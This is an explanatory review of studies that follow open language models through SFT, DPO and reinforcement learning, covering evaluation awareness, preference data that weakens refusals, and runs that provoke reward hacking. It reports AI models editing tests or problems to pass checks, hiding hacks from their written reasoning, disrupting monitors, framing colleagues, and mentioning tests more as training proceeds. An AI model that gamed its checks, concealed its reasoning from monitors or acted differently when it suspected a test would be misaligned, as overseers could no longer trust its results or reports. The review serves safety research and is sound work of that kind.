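cbai-eval-awareness's rerun of the start of 32B SFT was probably part of this project. Its model card gives no results, and Bharadwaj and Kirk don't report rates for those steps either. It is easy to see why someone would want them. The rate was already high at the first SFT checkpoints that Bharadwaj and Kirk plotted, and it slipped slightly after that, so the rise must have come earlier. How quickly it came is still unknown. The rerun's weights are public, as are the judge prompts, so another group could measure it.

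#### Disagreement about DPO

Two other studies compare models from the end of the same training stages. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) collected three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and used GPT-5.4 to score the answers for signs of evaluation awareness. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used two sets of harmful requests.

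| Study | Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and Kirk | 32B | High | Much lower | Higher again |
| Feng and colleagues | 32B | – | Similar to SFT | Much higher |
| Heidari and colleagues | 32B | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Heidari and colleagues | 7B | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

In all three studies, mentions of testing became more common in the 32B model during reinforcement learning. With 3,000 answers per checkpoint, the increase from 3.8% to 6.1% is about four standard errors, or somewhat less because the answers come in groups of three and are not fully independent. The effect of DPO is much less certain. The prompts and definitions differ between studies. Bharadwaj and Kirk counted any passage that their judge quoted as evidence, while Feng and colleagues counted only those that the judge also put in the category "test".

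DPO may also change what the model writes more than what it represents. Heidari and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones. It was present in the base model and separated the prompts better after SFT. It barely changed after that, and the directions from the SFT, DPO and final models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, found that Olmo 3 also became more likely after DPO to hide the influence of a planted hint. A low rate of mentioning testing is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell it is being tested. However, the activation measure hardly predicts which individual answers will mention testing.

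#### Do mentions of testing cause refusals?

Bharadwaj and Kirk checked whether the model behaves better when it suspects a test. They compared answers to the same Fortress prompt, some of which mentioned testing and some of which didn't. The answers that mentioned testing were somewhat more likely to be refusals, and this gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, although it varied a lot between checkpoints. Comparing answers to the same prompt is a good precaution because the prompts that look most like tests are often the ones that any model would refuse.

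Feng and colleagues located the 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differed most when the model mentioned testing, and held each at its average level from the rest of the reasoning. Mentions of testing almost disappeared. Refusals fell too, even in answers that would not have mentioned testing without the intervention. The text about testing accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. Suspicion of a test and refusal seem to depend on some of the same neurons in that model, so one can accompany the other without causing it.

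Recognition of tests is unlikely to be the main cause of the late decline on InstrumentalEval at 7B, since Heidari and colleagues found that it rose only slightly there, from 2.5% to 3.2%. It is a more serious possibility for the 32B model. Counting mentions of testing in the saved InstrumentalEval replies would be a first check, but it would have the same problem of replies being cut off at 1,024 tokens.

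### Internal geometry along the Tülu 3.1 run

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the model's internal state instead of its answers. A language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, and these lists can vary in many independent directions or in only a few. To measure this, Li and colleagues run thousands of text sequences through a checkpoint, take the last layer's numbers for the final token of each, and find the main directions in which they vary. If direction $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total variance, then

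$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

RankMe is roughly the number of directions the model effectively uses. If four directions each account for a quarter of the variance, RankMe is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, it drops to about 2.6.

In Tülu 3.1 8B, RankMe rose steadily during SFT, kept rising during DPO and fell steadily during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues relate the rise during DPO to its objective, which has the same form as the contrastive losses that train image models to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Those losses are known to spread a model's representations over more directions.

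Li and colleagues produced the SFT and DPO checkpoints by rerunning Ai2's public code with unchanged settings. The curve therefore joins separate training runs, so small jumps where the stages meet might not mean much, though this doesn't affect the trends within each stage.

#### The reversal between 16 and 256 attempts

Li and colleagues connect the fall in RankMe to a loss of variety in the model's answers. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. With $N$ samples, $c$ of them correct, the estimate for one problem is

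$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

They drew 512 samples for each problem in AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model beat the DPO model at pass@16, but at pass@256 it did worse than both the DPO model and an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint.

Suppose, for example, that the DPO model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 50% and 0%.

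| | Average pass@16 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before (10% and 1%) | 48% | 96% |
| After (50% and 0%) | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is more reliable on the first problem and has lost the second entirely, which shows up only with many attempts.

This reversal doesn't happen in every run. In Zeng and colleagues' test of Mistral Small 24B, the trained model was still well ahead at 128 attempts. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the fall in RankMe may not cause the loss of variety.

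The result still matters for safety studies, because the same narrowing could make a bad behaviour rare without removing it. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the decline they observed may have happened this way, with later training lowering the probability of instrumental answers but leaving the underlying representations in place. Their method can't detect this because it always picks the most likely token, so it would miss behaviour that appears in one of every fifty sampled answers. Sampling 256 answers to each of the 76 prompts could detect such behaviour. At 10,000 tokens per answer and the generation speed assumed earlier, this would cost just under $180 for one 7B checkpoint, excluding the cost of judging the answers.

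### Sampling error and judge error

Trajectory studies are easy to overinterpret because every bump in a plotted line looks like a real change. For two checkpoints tested on the same $n$ prompts, the standard error of the change in the rate is roughly $\sqrt{f/n}$, where $f$ is the share of prompts whose verdict flips. In Alparslan and colleagues' data, 26 of 76 verdicts flipped between SFT and DPO. The standard error is therefore 6.7 points, and a change has to reach about 13 points to stand out clearly from noise. With the same share of flips, detecting a 10-point change 80% of the time would take about 270 prompts, and a 5-point change about 1,070.

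Bharadwaj and Kirk collected 800 answers per checkpoint on each of their four larger benchmarks, but estimated the effective sample size at around 200 because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

With enough prompts, researchers can also test whether a peak is real by using half of the prompts to find the highest checkpoint and the other half to check whether it is still higher. If the peak was luck, it should mostly vanish in the second half.

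A judge's mistakes are harder to deal with than a small sample, since collecting more answers doesn't remove them. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a share $w$ of the others, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured} = w + (s-w)\times\text{true}$$

If a judge catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, a true fall from 40% to 5% would still show up as a fall, but with inaccurate rates, from 38% to 13.5%.

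The measured trend can also have the wrong direction if the judge's error rates change during the run. Suppose the true rate stays at 20% and the judge always catches 80% of real cases, but its false alarm rate drops from 25% to 5% as the model's writing becomes clearer. The measured rate would fall from 36% to 20% although the behaviour hadn't changed. Reinforcement learning changes length and style considerably, so this is a realistic worry for any study that relies on one judge.

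*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* covers many steps of the Think and RL-Zero runs. For some of its tests, it excludes checkpoints that can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones, so that a failure to understand the question isn't counted as a change in sycophancy. When it samples answers from Think models, it supplies an empty reasoning section so that the model answers at once. This avoids cutting reasoning off partway, but the results may not apply to the model as people normally use it.

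Some OLMo 2 checkpoints are duplicates. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which follows social bias through all of OLMo 2's training stages, the default weights of the 13B Instruct model are identical to its `step_360` branch. The default weights from the two earlier reinforcement learning rounds at 13B likewise match steps 480 and 180. Plotting both copies would add no evidence, but running the same test on both is an easy way to see how much the scores vary by chance.

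The most direct remedy for judge error is to have people label some of the answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. Alparslan and colleagues recommend human validation of a sample. Two people could read every answer from the SFT, DPO and final models in a few days, since there are 228 replies of at most 1,024 tokens each.

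## Studies that trace a behaviour to the data and retrain

Careful measurement can show that a model became less safe during DPO, but not which of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs caused the change. To find out, a researcher starts from the released SFT checkpoint, changes one thing about the preference data, runs DPO again and compares the result with a model trained on the original data.

Tracing a behaviour to the data and retraining requires the individual preference pairs, the training code and the settings, as well as checkpoints. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers who did this with Olmo 3, told Ai2 that the team could change one component and measure its effect without guessing which part of the pipeline mattered. DPO is the stage that takes the least compute to repeat. Goodfire started from Ai2's SFT checkpoints and trained its own DPO baselines rather than comparing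 against Ai2's official DPO model, because different hardware or software could also shift the results.

### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what DPO would change before running it. They used the Instruct preference data from Dolci and a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations down into a few active "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as an apology or a table. The method has six steps:

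1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's Instruct SFT data, then train a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on its activations.
2. Group features that tend to be active on the same texts. This gave 814 feature clusters, which might represent refusals or religious discussion, for example.
3. Run both responses in every preference pair through the model and record which features are active.
4. Sort the pairs into 512 topics, using the features active in either response and ignoring which response was preferred. A typical topic has about 400 pairs.
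5. For each topic and feature cluster, measure whether the features appear more in the preferred or the rejected responses, compared with the rest of the dataset.
6. Discard any effect that changes direction between two halves of the data, and rank the rest by size.

Step 5 starts with a score for each pair. For a cluster of $n$ features, it is

$$u = \frac{(\text{features present in the preferred response})-(\text{features present in the rejected one})}{n}$$

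A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of a response's tokens. Suppose a refusal cluster has ten features, and the preferred response contains one of them while the rejected response contains seven. This pair's score is (1 − 7)/10 = −0.6. If pairs about fictional crimes average −0.40 and all other pairs average −0.05, the difference is −0.35, and the method predicts that DPO will make refusals less common on that topic. Subtracting the other pairs' average matters because preferred responses may be longer in general, which would make almost any feature look preferred.

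The sorting in step 4 has to ignore the preference labels. Otherwise the method would group pairs by what the preferred response does, and its finding that the preferred responses in each group do the same thing would be circular.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared answers from before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method starts from features of the prompt, so it can find behaviours that appear only with certain kinds of request. Its predictions explained 58% of the variation.

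The 90% figure is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The comparison used prompts from Dolci, so it doesn't measure how well the predictions carry over to new requests. Many of the changes the first version found were also broad, such as changes in formatting or a shift towards a typical assistant's tone. A method could predict those changes well and still miss a rare safety problem.

They also tested whether they could undo a behaviour whose cause they knew. They altered about 5% of the SFT responses and 5% of the preference pairs to encourage mentions of goblins, and the trained model mentioned them in about half of its answers. Four changes to DPO each reduced these mentions substantially.

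### Harmful compliance in the preference data

The method predicted, among other things, that training on Dolci would weaken refusals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a less technical account of the same work, includes a typical preference pair. The prompt describes a fictional world without real-world ethics and instructs the model to play a rogue AI looking for a dealer. The preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses.

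The problem may predate Dolci. Goodfire's earlier project, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests that included formatting instructions after SFT, but complied with them after DPO.

To find the pairs responsible in Dolci, Bhalla and colleagues used a simpler method than the feature clusters. They computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the SFT model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They scored every response by how far its activations pointed in that direction, and ranked the pairs by how much higher the rejected response scored than the preferred one. Then they removed the top 1%, 3% or 5% of pairs and reran DPO. For Dolci, 5% is about 13,000 pairs.

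They also tried keeping every pair and changing the loss, a method they call reward shaping:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\lambda(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

Here $\beta\Delta$ is the usual quantity inside the DPO objective, $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses in standard deviations, and $\lambda$ is a negative number. With $\lambda=-2$, a pair whose chosen response scores 1.5 lower than the rejected one gets an extra +3. This has the same effect on the loss as if the model had already mostly learned that preference, so at the start of training the pair's gradient is a tenth of its normal size. If the chosen response scores 1.5 higher, the gradient nearly doubles. A pair that favours refusing by this margin therefore starts with about 20 times the weight of a pair that favours complying by the same margin.

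The table shows the results for four models. The first three used Dolci, while Tülu 3 70B used its own preference data. "Capability" is an average over 17 tasks.

| Model and measure | SFT | Normal DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 3 7B**: harmful responses | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
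| Capability | 54.1 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| **Olmo 3.1 32B**: harmful responses | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Capability | 58.8 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**: harmful responses | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| Capability | 40.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| **Tülu 3 70B**: harmful responses | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
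| Harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Capability | 50.7 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 63.1 |

Removing 5% of the pairs brought the harmful response rate back to the SFT level in Llama and well below it in the other three models. Capability fell by at most one point. The filtered models answered somewhat fewer harmless requests than the normal DPO models, but more than the SFT models.

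The results also fill a gap in Latif and colleagues' comparison of stages, which did not measure needless refusals. Normal DPO made every model more willing to answer harmless requests, so the rise in unsafe answers was partly a side effect of a real improvement. Goodfire describes training on the corrected data as a gain in both safety and performance. Olmo 3 7B's harmful response rate and capability score did improve, but its willingness to answer harmless requests did not.

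Reward shaping reduced harmful responses the most, and Bhalla and colleagues consider it the most consistent method. But three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than they had after SFT, and Olmo 3 7B failed to answer about one in five. Simple filtering looks like the better choice at 7B, while the two methods are close at 32B.

A third method pushes the model's activations away from the refusal direction during training, so that the model must learn to refuse more strongly to compensate. It did less for the Olmo models, leaving the rate of harmful responses at 9.4% for the 7B model and 11.6% for the 32B model. A fourth method adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model learns to show it only when asked. This did not consistently improve refusals, and Bhalla and colleagues dropped it.

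#### What the filtered runs rule out

In the filtered runs, DPO on the remaining 95% of the pairs made three models less likely to give harmful responses than they had been after SFT, so the content of the pairs must matter. This is strong evidence against two explanations that were consistent with the checkpoint results alone: that DPO makes models more compliant whatever the data, and that the SFT models were unusually cautious.

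It is harder to say how much of the original rise the removed pairs caused. Dolci also contains pairs that favour refusing, and these had more influence once the opposing pairs were gone. Filtering Olmo 3 7B's data lowered its harmful response rate by 7.4 points, although normal DPO had raised it by only 1.2. The 7.4 points measure the effect of removing those pairs from this particular dataset. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also found Olmo 3 less safe after DPO, and it points out that researchers can retrain without the harmful data and still not understand how the data changes a model's values.

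Several weaknesses could affect the exact numbers. Bhalla and colleagues report one run per setting, and for the 7B and 8B models they show the best of several settings, which makes the methods look more effective. This selection matters less for filtering at 32B and 70B, where they tried only the 5% filter. Their main comparison also lacks a run with a random 5% of pairs removed. Some of the test prompts come from WildJailbreak, which also supplies training prompts for Dolci, so the models may do worse on less familiar attacks. None of these runs used the preference data for Olmo 3's Think branch, so they don't explain the rise there.

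### A cluster that nobody had thought to test

The version of the method that starts from prompts found very specific problems. One involved a group of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. In these pairs, the preferred response is a detailed scene and the rejected one is a polite refusal. No ordinary benchmark would include such requests, so comparing checkpoints on existing tests would have missed this problem.

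Bhalla and colleagues measured the change in Llama 3.1 8B trained on Olmo's data, although Ai2's account describes it as a change in Olmo. They wrote 100 test prompts for this behaviour and 100 for each of three others that the method had found.

| Behaviour | SFT | Normal DPO | Best data filter | Best reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-fiction content (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | – |
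| Made-up links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Praise for users asking about physics (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80 |

The method correctly predicted that all four would increase, but the fixes mostly failed. Only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable, and it was small. For the fan fiction, one filter removed the whole cluster, about 780 pairs, and the score rose slightly to 3.91. Another removed about 260 pairs by keyword and barely changed the score.

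Retraining was useful here because it showed that DPO had almost the same effect without the fan-fiction pairs, even though they directly reward the behaviour and looked like an obvious cause. Bhalla and colleagues later found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. They suggest that the model had learned the behaviour from these stories and that other, loosely related preference pairs strengthened it. Similarly, after the team removed 9,732 pairs with links in the preferred response, the model still made up almost ten times as many links as before DPO. It may have learned to sound authoritative in general, with links as one way of doing so.

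*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports similar trouble with filtering SFT data. The researchers scored 25,000 training examples by how likely each was to contribute to a behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained from an OLMo midtraining checkpoint. They compared this with removing examples at random, a control missing from Goodfire's main comparison. Filtering could fail because a behaviour comes from a slight tendency in thousands of examples, none of which looks suspicious. The base model might also already have the behaviour, so that almost any chat training could bring it out.

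### Changing only the last stretch of pretraining

A stage's effect can also depend on training that happened long before it. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested this with OLMo 2 1B. They took a checkpoint from early in pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens, and made six copies. Each copy trained on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of what it had already seen, from a different kind of text:

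- educational web pages
- web pages selected by a different filter
- writing about values and how AI should behave
- safety text, consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- web pages about maths
- synthetic educational text

All six models then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some safety data, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs. Lu and colleagues repeated the SFT, DPO and evaluation with three seeds.

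After SFT, the web and safety copies looked almost the same. They refused 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful requests, averaged over three benchmarks. DPO lowered refusals in both, but by different amounts:

| Benchmark | Points lost, web copy | Points lost, safety copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
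| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

In checkpoints saved during DPO, the safety copy starts slightly below the web copy, overtakes it and finishes about 7 points higher. Its advantage therefore can't come from a higher starting point. XSTest accounts for about two thirds of the average difference, so the size of the effect depends a lot on which benchmarks are used.

The best evidence comes from two more copies that Lu and colleagues trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO removed an average of 20.9 points of refusal from the copy that saw the safety text last and 35.9 from the copy that saw it first. Because the data was the same, only the order or chance can explain the difference.

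The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach the web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. Refusals can therefore drop sharply during training on a maths reward, at least in a very small model. Lu and colleagues did not do a run with shuffled rewards, so the drop may have little to do with rewarding correct answers.

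#### How far the result carries

It isn't clear that the effect is specific to safety text. After DPO, the copy trained on synthetic educational text refused about as often as the safety copy, and the difference was not statistically significant. The text about values gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text.

The safety copy did not clearly become safer, either. It also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. The effect that survived DPO was mainly a habit of refusing. The refusal counts seem sound, though. Lu and colleagues identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", and a trained classifier's output matched 97–99% of those labels.

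The effect also shrank in models that had already been pretrained on more data. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining, the difference fell from about 9 points to 3, with a standard deviation of 4.5. After 4 trillion, it was about 0.5. The last phase of a real pretraining run can be much longer than 500 million tokens, so its content could still matter in a finished model, but this experiment doesn't test that. The result held in a second 1B model, Pythia, where DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy.

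The models were also very weak, scoring about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, which is no better than guessing. The three seeds start at SFT, and each kind of text seems to have had only one pretraining run, so the error bars leave out random variation in pretraining, the step the experiment was about.

Even so, the study matters for comparisons between stages, because two SFT checkpoints can pass the same tests and still change differently when trained on the same DPO data. A rise in unsafe answers after DPO therefore doesn't depend on the preference data alone. Bhalla and colleagues' baselines are consistent with this. The same Dolci pairs raised harmful responses by 6.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 5.3 in Olmo 3.1 32B and 1.2 in Olmo 3 7B, though those models differ in many other ways.

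### Training for longer on the same data

The simplest rerun changes only the length of training. A lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt made *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* by training Ai2's 7B Think model for roughly one more pass over its reinforcement learning data, with the original settings. Its average safety score rose from 70.7 to 74.5 and its instruction-following score from 64.9 to 71.5, but its open-ended chat score fell from 52.1 to 41.6. The model card describes the result as a "drop-in upgrade", which is hard to reconcile with the loss in chat.

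The safety gain is plausible but uncertain. The card describes a 1.6-point drop in coding as noise, without giving error bars or repeat runs, and the safety change is only a little more than twice that size. The safety score is also a single average, so the model could have become better at spotting harmful requests or just more inclined to refuse. Safety also rose in Ai2's own extension of the 32B Think run, which is some support for the gain, but neither extension has a second seed.

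The Darmstadt model is most useful for its original purpose, as the control in the lab's logic-puzzle experiment. Comparing the puzzle-trained model with Ai2's original would have mixed the effect of the puzzles with that of the extra training steps, which apparently can move a safety score by several points without new data.

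## New runs that provoke reward hacking

Retraining can explain a behaviour that researchers have already found in a released model. But reward hacking is hard to find in released models because developers try to remove it during development. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes agents trained on a mixture of tasks, is unusually open about this. In early experiments, its models earned rewards by looking up fixes in a project's version history or copying working code left in the environment. The developers then deleted the history and the leftover code and protected the test files. Later runs, which a team would normally release, should contain much less of this behaviour.

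Published logs are rarely helpful for studying reward hacking, because a reward curve can't distinguish hacks from correct answers and the Olmo 3 release doesn't include the rollouts that could. Several groups have therefore trained open models on tasks with a known loophole, saving checkpoints or rollouts during training.

### Recording the true reward separately

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of the simplest of these tasks. It puts the arithmetic game that TinyZero used into two small program files. One holds the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other holds the test. The model has to return both files, so it can change the problem or the test as well as fill in the blank.

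Each answer gets two scores. The earned reward, $R_{\text{proxy}}$, is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, $R_{\text{true}}$, is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. Training uses the earned reward and a basic reward for format, while the true reward only goes into the log. An answer counts as a hack if it earns the reward without solving the original problem. Averaged over many answers,

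$$\text{hacking rate} = \overline{R}_{\text{proxy}}-\overline{R}_{\text{true}}+\Pr(R_{\text{proxy}}=0,\ R_{\text{true}}=1)$$

The last term covers correct answers that fail the test, for example because the model broke one of the files. It should be small, so the gap between the two curves is close to the hacking rate. If the average earned reward is 0.95 and the average true reward is 0.05, at least 90% of the answers are hacks.

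Few realistic tasks allow such a clean measurement, because a developer who could check the true goal easily and exactly would normally train on that check.

### What a few bad examples can do

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight Qwen and Llama models, from 3B to 8B, with GRPO and no extra SFT. Six got better at the game without using the loophole. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack.

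They then added an SFT stage. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, as developers commonly do. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the answers that passed included roughly 190 of these cheats, about 1.2% of the data.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but after SFT on this data and the same reinforcement learning, it hacked in 96.3% of its answers. When the team removed the bad examples and repeated both stages, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. This is strong evidence that the bad examples caused the change, though the experiment used only one model and the paper reports no repeat runs.

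The paper's results include exceptions to its statement that all the models learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B stayed below 20%.

In a follow-up experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the SFT set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama 3.2 3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time at every level. The 5% set contains 100 hacks, fewer than the 190 or so that had little effect on the same model before, so the share of hacks in the data seems to matter more than their number. Qwen2.5 3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set, well below the 60% it had reached without SFT, possibly because the honest examples reduced hacking more than the hacks increased it.

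SFT also affected how the models cheated. The 7B model, which had been trained on o4-mini's hacks, changed the test, while the 3B model trained without SFT changed the problem.

#### Transfer to other coding problems

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the models on HumanEval and LeetCode problems. Each model could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. GPT-5-nano judged whether a solution that passed the visible tests was a real attempt or only returned the answers those tests expected.

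| Model | HumanEval, earlier | HumanEval, after RL | LeetCode, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (untrained) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (untrained) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after SFT) | 17% | 10% |

The models had not practised this kind of cheating in Countdown, so they seem to have learned something broader than one trick. However, the HumanEval prompt used the same two-file format and also told the model that only passing the tests counted, so the result shows transfer to new problems in a familiar setting.

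The percentages are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so they depend on the model's coding ability as well as how often it cheats. Suppose a model produces 57 honest passes and 3 cheats, a rate of 5%. If training on Countdown makes it worse at coding and the honest passes fall to 12, the rate rises to 20% even though the number of cheats is still 3.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that lost ability explains all of the cheating on other tasks. When the team trained the 7B model with a penalty for hacking, larger penalties reduced the cheating rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. Rewarding hacks in Countdown therefore probably caused much of the cheating on these other tasks.

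The project takes little compute to repeat, since no experiment took more than 60 hours on two A40 GPUs. The team released the environment and the scripts for generating training data, so other researchers can make their own checkpoints.

### From hacking to other misbehaviour

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack its coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Outsiders couldn't check this because neither the models nor the training setup was public. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) and OpenAI's open-weights GPT-OSS (20B and 120B). They reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026).

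The models trained on competitive programming problems. Passing the tests earned 4 points and using the required reasoning format earned 1. The tests had the same three weaknesses as in Anthropic's study, each of which let a wrong solution pass. Golechha and colleagues chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The smaller models being trained could rarely pass the tests with a correct solution, and the trainer skipped groups in which every answer got the same reward, so early updates probably came mostly from groups where at least one answer exploited a weakness in the tests.

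The models learned about the weaknesses in one of two ways:

- In the prompted runs, the system prompt described the weaknesses and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty.
- In the document runs, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles and posts describing the weaknesses, and the prompt didn't mention them. Both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds. Neither GPT-OSS model did.

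A configuration mistake produced a third set of runs that combined the documents with the prompt, and all four models learned to reward hack in these runs.

Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on documents almost never hacked without a hint. They had learned from the documents that the hacks existed, and reinforcement learning then trained them to use those hacks habitually.

#### How far the misbehaviour spread

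Golechha and colleagues tested the trained models with some of Anthropic's misalignment evaluations. They had Claude Opus 4.6 apply a stricter standard than the original judges, which had counted gibberish and confused answers as misaligned. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for some of the highest-scoring runs.

| Run | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Reported overall score |
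|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, no KL penalty | 1% | 18% | 4.0% |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B, no KL penalty | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B, no KL penalty | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The overall score also includes two sets of questions about the model's views, on which these runs scored between 1% and 8%. The team says it dropped two of Anthropic's six tests, but the overall score is the sum of the four remaining results divided by six, so the dropped tests were apparently counted as zeros. Dividing by four would raise every overall score by half, and the highest would become 19.3%.

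Either way, most of the effect comes from a single test, framing a colleague, which contributes 65 of the 77 points behind the highest score. This is some evidence of misbehaviour beyond coding, but not evidence that the model has become malicious in general.

As a control, the team repeated the training with the weaknesses fixed. In the document runs, Olmo 32B scored significantly higher overall than its control. The control is especially important for this model because training on the documents alone had already raised its score. The result for Olmo 7B is less clear, because its control also drifted towards misalignment. In the runs that combined documents and prompt, three models scored higher than their controls, but GPT-OSS 120B scored significantly lower.

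Golechha and colleagues describe the spread as inconsistent, which seems right. They chose most of the tested checkpoints by hand, from just after hacking peaked. That is a sensible place to look for side effects, but it gives little evidence of when those effects began. They evaluated every checkpoint for seed 1 of the Olmo 7B document runs, so that run can show how hacking and misalignment rose over time.

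#### Hacking without mentioning it

Olmo 32B learned to hack with or without the KL penalty, but the penalty unexpectedly changed its reasoning. The reasoning usually mentioned the hack in runs without the penalty, but often described an honest attempt at the problem in runs with it. The penalty discourages text that the original model would not have written, which could include an open plan to cheat. Golechha and colleagues first saw this difference in only a few runs, but later runs with three seeds each showed it too.

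This gives anyone who monitors training by reading the model's reasoning a reason to check the final answers directly too, as this project's hack detectors did.

The project released its environments, synthetic documents, prompts and settings, and some checkpoints and rollouts. It did not release the training code because the code depends on internal systems, but there is a guide to repeating the runs with a public library. The rollouts make this release more useful for research on reward hacking than Olmo 3's own release.

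### Choosing checkpoints by reward

Testing checkpoints at even intervals can waste most of an evaluation budget if the behaviour changes suddenly. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used the reward curve to decide which checkpoints to test. They started with the earliest one that had a recorded reward, then went through the rest of the run in order, choosing a checkpoint each time the reward was at least 0.05 higher than at the last one chosen. They always included the checkpoint with the highest reward.

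Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every ten steps from step 10 to step 80, with rewards of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.58, 0.61, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.63. The rule picks steps 10, 40 and 60, plus step 70 for the highest reward. A researcher then tests four checkpoints instead of eight and still covers the jump from 0.44 to 0.58 at step 40.

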